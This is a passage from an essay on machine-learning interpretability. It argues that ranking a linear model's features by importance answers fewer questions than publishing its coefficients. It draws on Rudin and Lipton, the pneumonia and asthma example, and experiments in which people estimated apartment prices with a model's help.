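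This is the best argument for the hospital's lasso, but it supports publishing the coefficients, not the ranking. One of Rudin's examples shows the difference. A machine learning algorithm produced a scoring system for the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. The system adds one point for each of four features, including having at least two prior arrests and being 18 to 24 at release, and subtracts a point for being 40 or older.

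| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

Suppose a 30-year-old has a score of 1, which means a risk of 50%. With the same record, a 20-year-old would have a risk of 73.1% and a 45-year-old a risk of 26.9%. The model is very easy to understand, but each point adds 1 to the log-odds, so all five coefficients have the same size and ranking by coefficient gives a five-way tie. Standardising would break the tie, but only by how common each feature is among prisoners, which doesn't affect any one person's score.

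A complete list of features, even an unranked one, also shows what a model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this. With a readable model, a judge could see that it was missing and consider it separately. A list of only the top ten features wouldn't establish this, because seriousness could be ranked eleventh.

### Different models with the same ranking

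Any score based on the absolute size of the coefficients ranks the features in the same order for the models 2x₁ + x₂ and −2x₁ − x₂. For a person with a value of 1 on both features, the first model predicts 3 and the second −3. If a bank approved only people with positive predictions, it would reject under the second model everyone it approved under the first.

Reversing the signs is only one way to do this. The table compares 2x₁ + x₂ with five other models. If the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, shuffling x₁ changes the predictions of all six models more than shuffling x₂ does, so x₁ ranks first.

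| What differs | Other model | Person (x₁, x₂) | Prediction of 2x₁ + x₂ | Prediction of other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | −2x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) | 3 | −3 |
| Sizes | 1.1x₁ + x₂ | (1, −1.5) | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Intercept | 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 |
| Shape | 2\|x₁\| + x₂ | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Interaction | 2x₁ + x₁x₂ | (−0.5, 2) | 1 | −2 |

A feature ranking that leaves out the sign of each coefficient can hide a dangerous error. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment and so died less often. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care urgently, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had protected them. A doctor could spot the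 problem from the minus sign on asthma, but a ranking with asthma near the top would look reassuring, since doctors expect asthma to matter in pneumonia.

Some questions depend only on the order. Suppose a hospital can afford a backup for one instrument, and all its instruments are equally likely to fail. The engineer needs to know which failure would damage the predictions most, which a permutation ranking shows. If the instrument ranked second fails three times as often as the first, however, the order is not enough. The hospital should back up the second if a failure of the first does twice as much damage, but the first if it does four times as much. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the engineer also needs to know how much damage each failure does.

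### Ten thousand coefficients

The claim that nothing is hidden in a linear model also assumes that a person can understand the whole model. Lipton distinguishes several meanings of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which isn't possible for a linear model with thousands of features. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning, which isn't the case for a linear model with heavily engineered features. Lipton concludes that a large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

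Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, use Lipton's categories but count linear models as decomposable, because the size and sign of each weight indicate the feature's contribution. This is true of the contribution to the prediction, but Lipton points out that a model of flu risk could give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People in these groups may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so leaving those features out could make the weight positive.

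Merry and colleagues use a regression with 10,000 features to distinguish describing a model from explaining it. In their framework, an explanation consists of claims about parts of the model, each supported by evidence, and an account of how the parts combine. The claims are easy to write for this regression, because each feature j adds βⱼ to the prediction per unit, and 10,000 such claims cover the whole model. But the account of how the parts combine is only that their contributions add up, which tells the reader little more than that the model is linear. If the features fell into meaningful groups, such as demographics and laboratory results, an analyst could explain each group and then how the groups combine. Automatically generated features may have no such groups.

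A ranking can solve this problem by directing the reader to the few features that matter, but only if the coefficients further down are small enough that those features together contribute little to the predictions. Suppose the features are standardised and uncorrelated, and the top ten have coefficients of 1. If the other 9,990 have coefficients of 0.01, the top ten account for 91% of the variance of the predictions. If the others have coefficients of 0.05, the top ten account for only 29%, although each top-ten coefficient is still 20 times as large as any of the rest. The top-ten list is the same in both cases, but it summarises only the first model well.

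Merry and colleagues also argue that feature attributions are not explanations by themselves, because they don't include a hypothesis about the model's behaviour. This is true of a bare list, but an analyst can easily supply the hypothesis by naming the kind of reliance the ranking measures. For example, "Shuffling the kidney marker raises the error more than shuffling any other feature" is a testable claim about the hospital's model, and a permutation ranking is evidence for it.

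They apply their framework to PREDICT, a heart disease risk model with 12 predictors and three interactions that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. They first explain each predictor separately; for example, an extra year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. They then combine the predictors into four groups and the groups into a whole. They wrote the explanation for academics familiar with predictive models, and they say that readers' acceptance of it would be evidence that the framework works. But readers can accept an explanation as accurate without being able to use it.

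### Experiments with human readers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people can do with a small linear model. In four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. The smaller model was

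price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how they presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the actual price of each. For twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The smaller model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who noticed the odd layout should have given a much lower estimate.

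The table shows the results in standard deviations, approximated from the reported test statistics. The third column compares people who saw two coefficients with the other groups who had a model. The last column covers the apartment with three bathrooms and compares people who saw coefficients with people who didn't. "Worse" means they stayed closer to the model's excessive price.

| Experiment | Participants | Guessing the model's predictions | Correcting its mistake |
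|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9 better | 0.2 worse |
| 2. Prices a tenth as high | 750 | 1.0 better | 0.3 worse |
| 3. Own estimate before seeing the model | 1,000 | not tested | no clear difference |
| 4. No warning about odd layouts | 397 | not tested | 0.4 worse |
| 4. Warning about odd layouts | 403 | not tested | no clear difference |

People who saw two coefficients were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden. Following the predictions more closely would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than participants on average.

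People who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw none. Rudin recommends sparse models partly because people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. Eight is within that range, so a model can be sparse by this standard and still have too many coefficients for its readers to handle.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment fits this account, because the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out the layout. But the message also included a request to consider the layout, which might have removed the difference whatever its cause. The experiments also tested only laypeople on one prediction task, and doctors who use the same model every day might do better.

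The researchers found the mistake from the coefficients. They noticed that $350,000 per bathroom would produce absurd prices for some layouts, and they used this to design the odd apartments. But they were experts looking for a flaw, and the same coefficients seem to have made other readers less likely to correct the mistake.

Nobody in these experiments saw a ranking, and one would have been less useful than the coefficients for both tasks. Bathrooms rank first by raw coefficient, but floor area ranks first after standardising. Across the 20 ordinary apartments in the first experiment, one standard deviation of floor area changes the predicted price by about $400,000, compared with about $150,000 for bathrooms. A participant couldn't use either ranking to work out a price or to see that a third bathroom adds $350,000 to a small apartment.

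*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also found little effect on accuracy in a later experiment with a different task, predicting demand for bicycles. Participants who saw plots of how the model used each feature had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no correlation between giving people explanations and how well people and AI systems perform together.

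Haufe and colleagues also warn against using human judgement as the only test of an explanation. An expert may reject a correct explanation because it describes a pattern nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it sounds familiar. Experiments with readers can show whether a ranking is useful, but the analyst still has to check it against the model.

Researchers could test rankings directly by showing some people a ranking, others the coefficients and others neither. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), a study of 340 people, uses two suitable measures: whether participants can predict an AI system's output, and whether they can change that output by altering one attribute of a case. A person with only a ranking would know which attribute to try first but would have to guess whether to raise or lower it.

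### Causes, counterfactuals and understanding

Part of the disagreement about rankings is over what an explanation has to provide. One view is that explaining something means giving its causes. A deployed linear model's predictions can be explained this way, because changing an input changes the output by a known amount. Ranking these effects lists the causes of the prediction in order of strength, but if the model predicts a patient's illness, the illness itself may have quite different causes. Rudin makes the same distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

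Another view is that an explanation should say what changes to the inputs would have changed the result. Suppose a bank approves a loan when 2x₁ + x₂ − 4 is above zero, and an applicant has values of 1 and 1.4. The score is −0.6, so the applicant needs to raise x₁ by more than 0.3 or x₂ by more than 0.6. Calculating this requires the coefficients, the intercept and the applicant's values. A ranking by raw coefficient shows only that x₁ needs a smaller change than x₂, not the direction or amount. Even that doesn't help if x₁ is something the applicant can't choose to change, such as age.

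Rudin doubts that explanations of this kind are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that matters differs from person to person. One applicant may find it easier to pay off a debt, another to earn more. Changing an input may also change only the prediction, as with the blood tests. An applicant who raises x₂ may get the loan but be no more likely to repay it.

A third way to judge an explanation is by what its readers can do afterwards. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour, rather than what appeals to the modeller, should determine what counts as interpretable. By this standard, the two coefficients explained the apartment model well enough for people to predict its output, but not to correct its mistakes.

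People may not need an explanation at all. Lipton points out that if trusting a model just means being confident that it predicts well, evidence of accuracy is enough. He also warns that insisting on transparent models to win doctors' trust could conflict with the aim of improving health care if opaque models predict better. Rudin replies that opaque models often don't predict better when the features are meaningful. In data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

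Accuracy tests on past patients would not have revealed the pneumonia model's problem, because those patients received the same aggressive treatment as the ones in the training data. The hospital could find the problem by reading the signs of the model's coefficients, or by running a trial in which the model guides care for some patients and not others. The trial would measure harm directly and would work even for a model that nobody can read, but reading the signs costs much less and doesn't put patients at risk.

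### Which questions a ranking answers

For the hospital's lasso, the four premises hold for some questions and not for others.

| Question | What the reader needs |
|---|---|
| Scrambling which feature would most increase the model's error? | a permutation ranking |
| Which recorded features does the model ignore? | the full list of features with nonzero coefficients |
| Why is this patient's predicted risk above average? | the coefficients, the patient's values and the feature averages |
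| What change would take this patient off the high-risk list? | the coefficients, the intercept, the patient's values and the cut-off |
| Why does the model give weight to sex? | the coefficients, and data on how sex relates to the other features and to death |
| Would lowering the kidney marker prevent deaths? | a causal study, such as a randomised trial |

If the question is about the boosted trees instead, the analyst has no coefficients to read. They can compute a permutation ranking from the trees, but to find out what would change a patient's prediction, they have to alter that patient's inputs and rerun the model.

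People therefore need to know different things about the same model. Haufe and colleagues describe a developer who wants to remove unused features, a physician who wants to know whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a regulator who wants to know whether sex or race unduly affects its decisions. The developer can work from the complete list of features with nonzero coefficients. The physician can use the same list to decide which features to investigate, but needs medical evidence to judge whether they are biologically relevant. The regulator can change the recorded sex in a set of applications and measure how much the scores change, but whether the effect is undue depends on what sex contributes to the prediction and on what the law allows.
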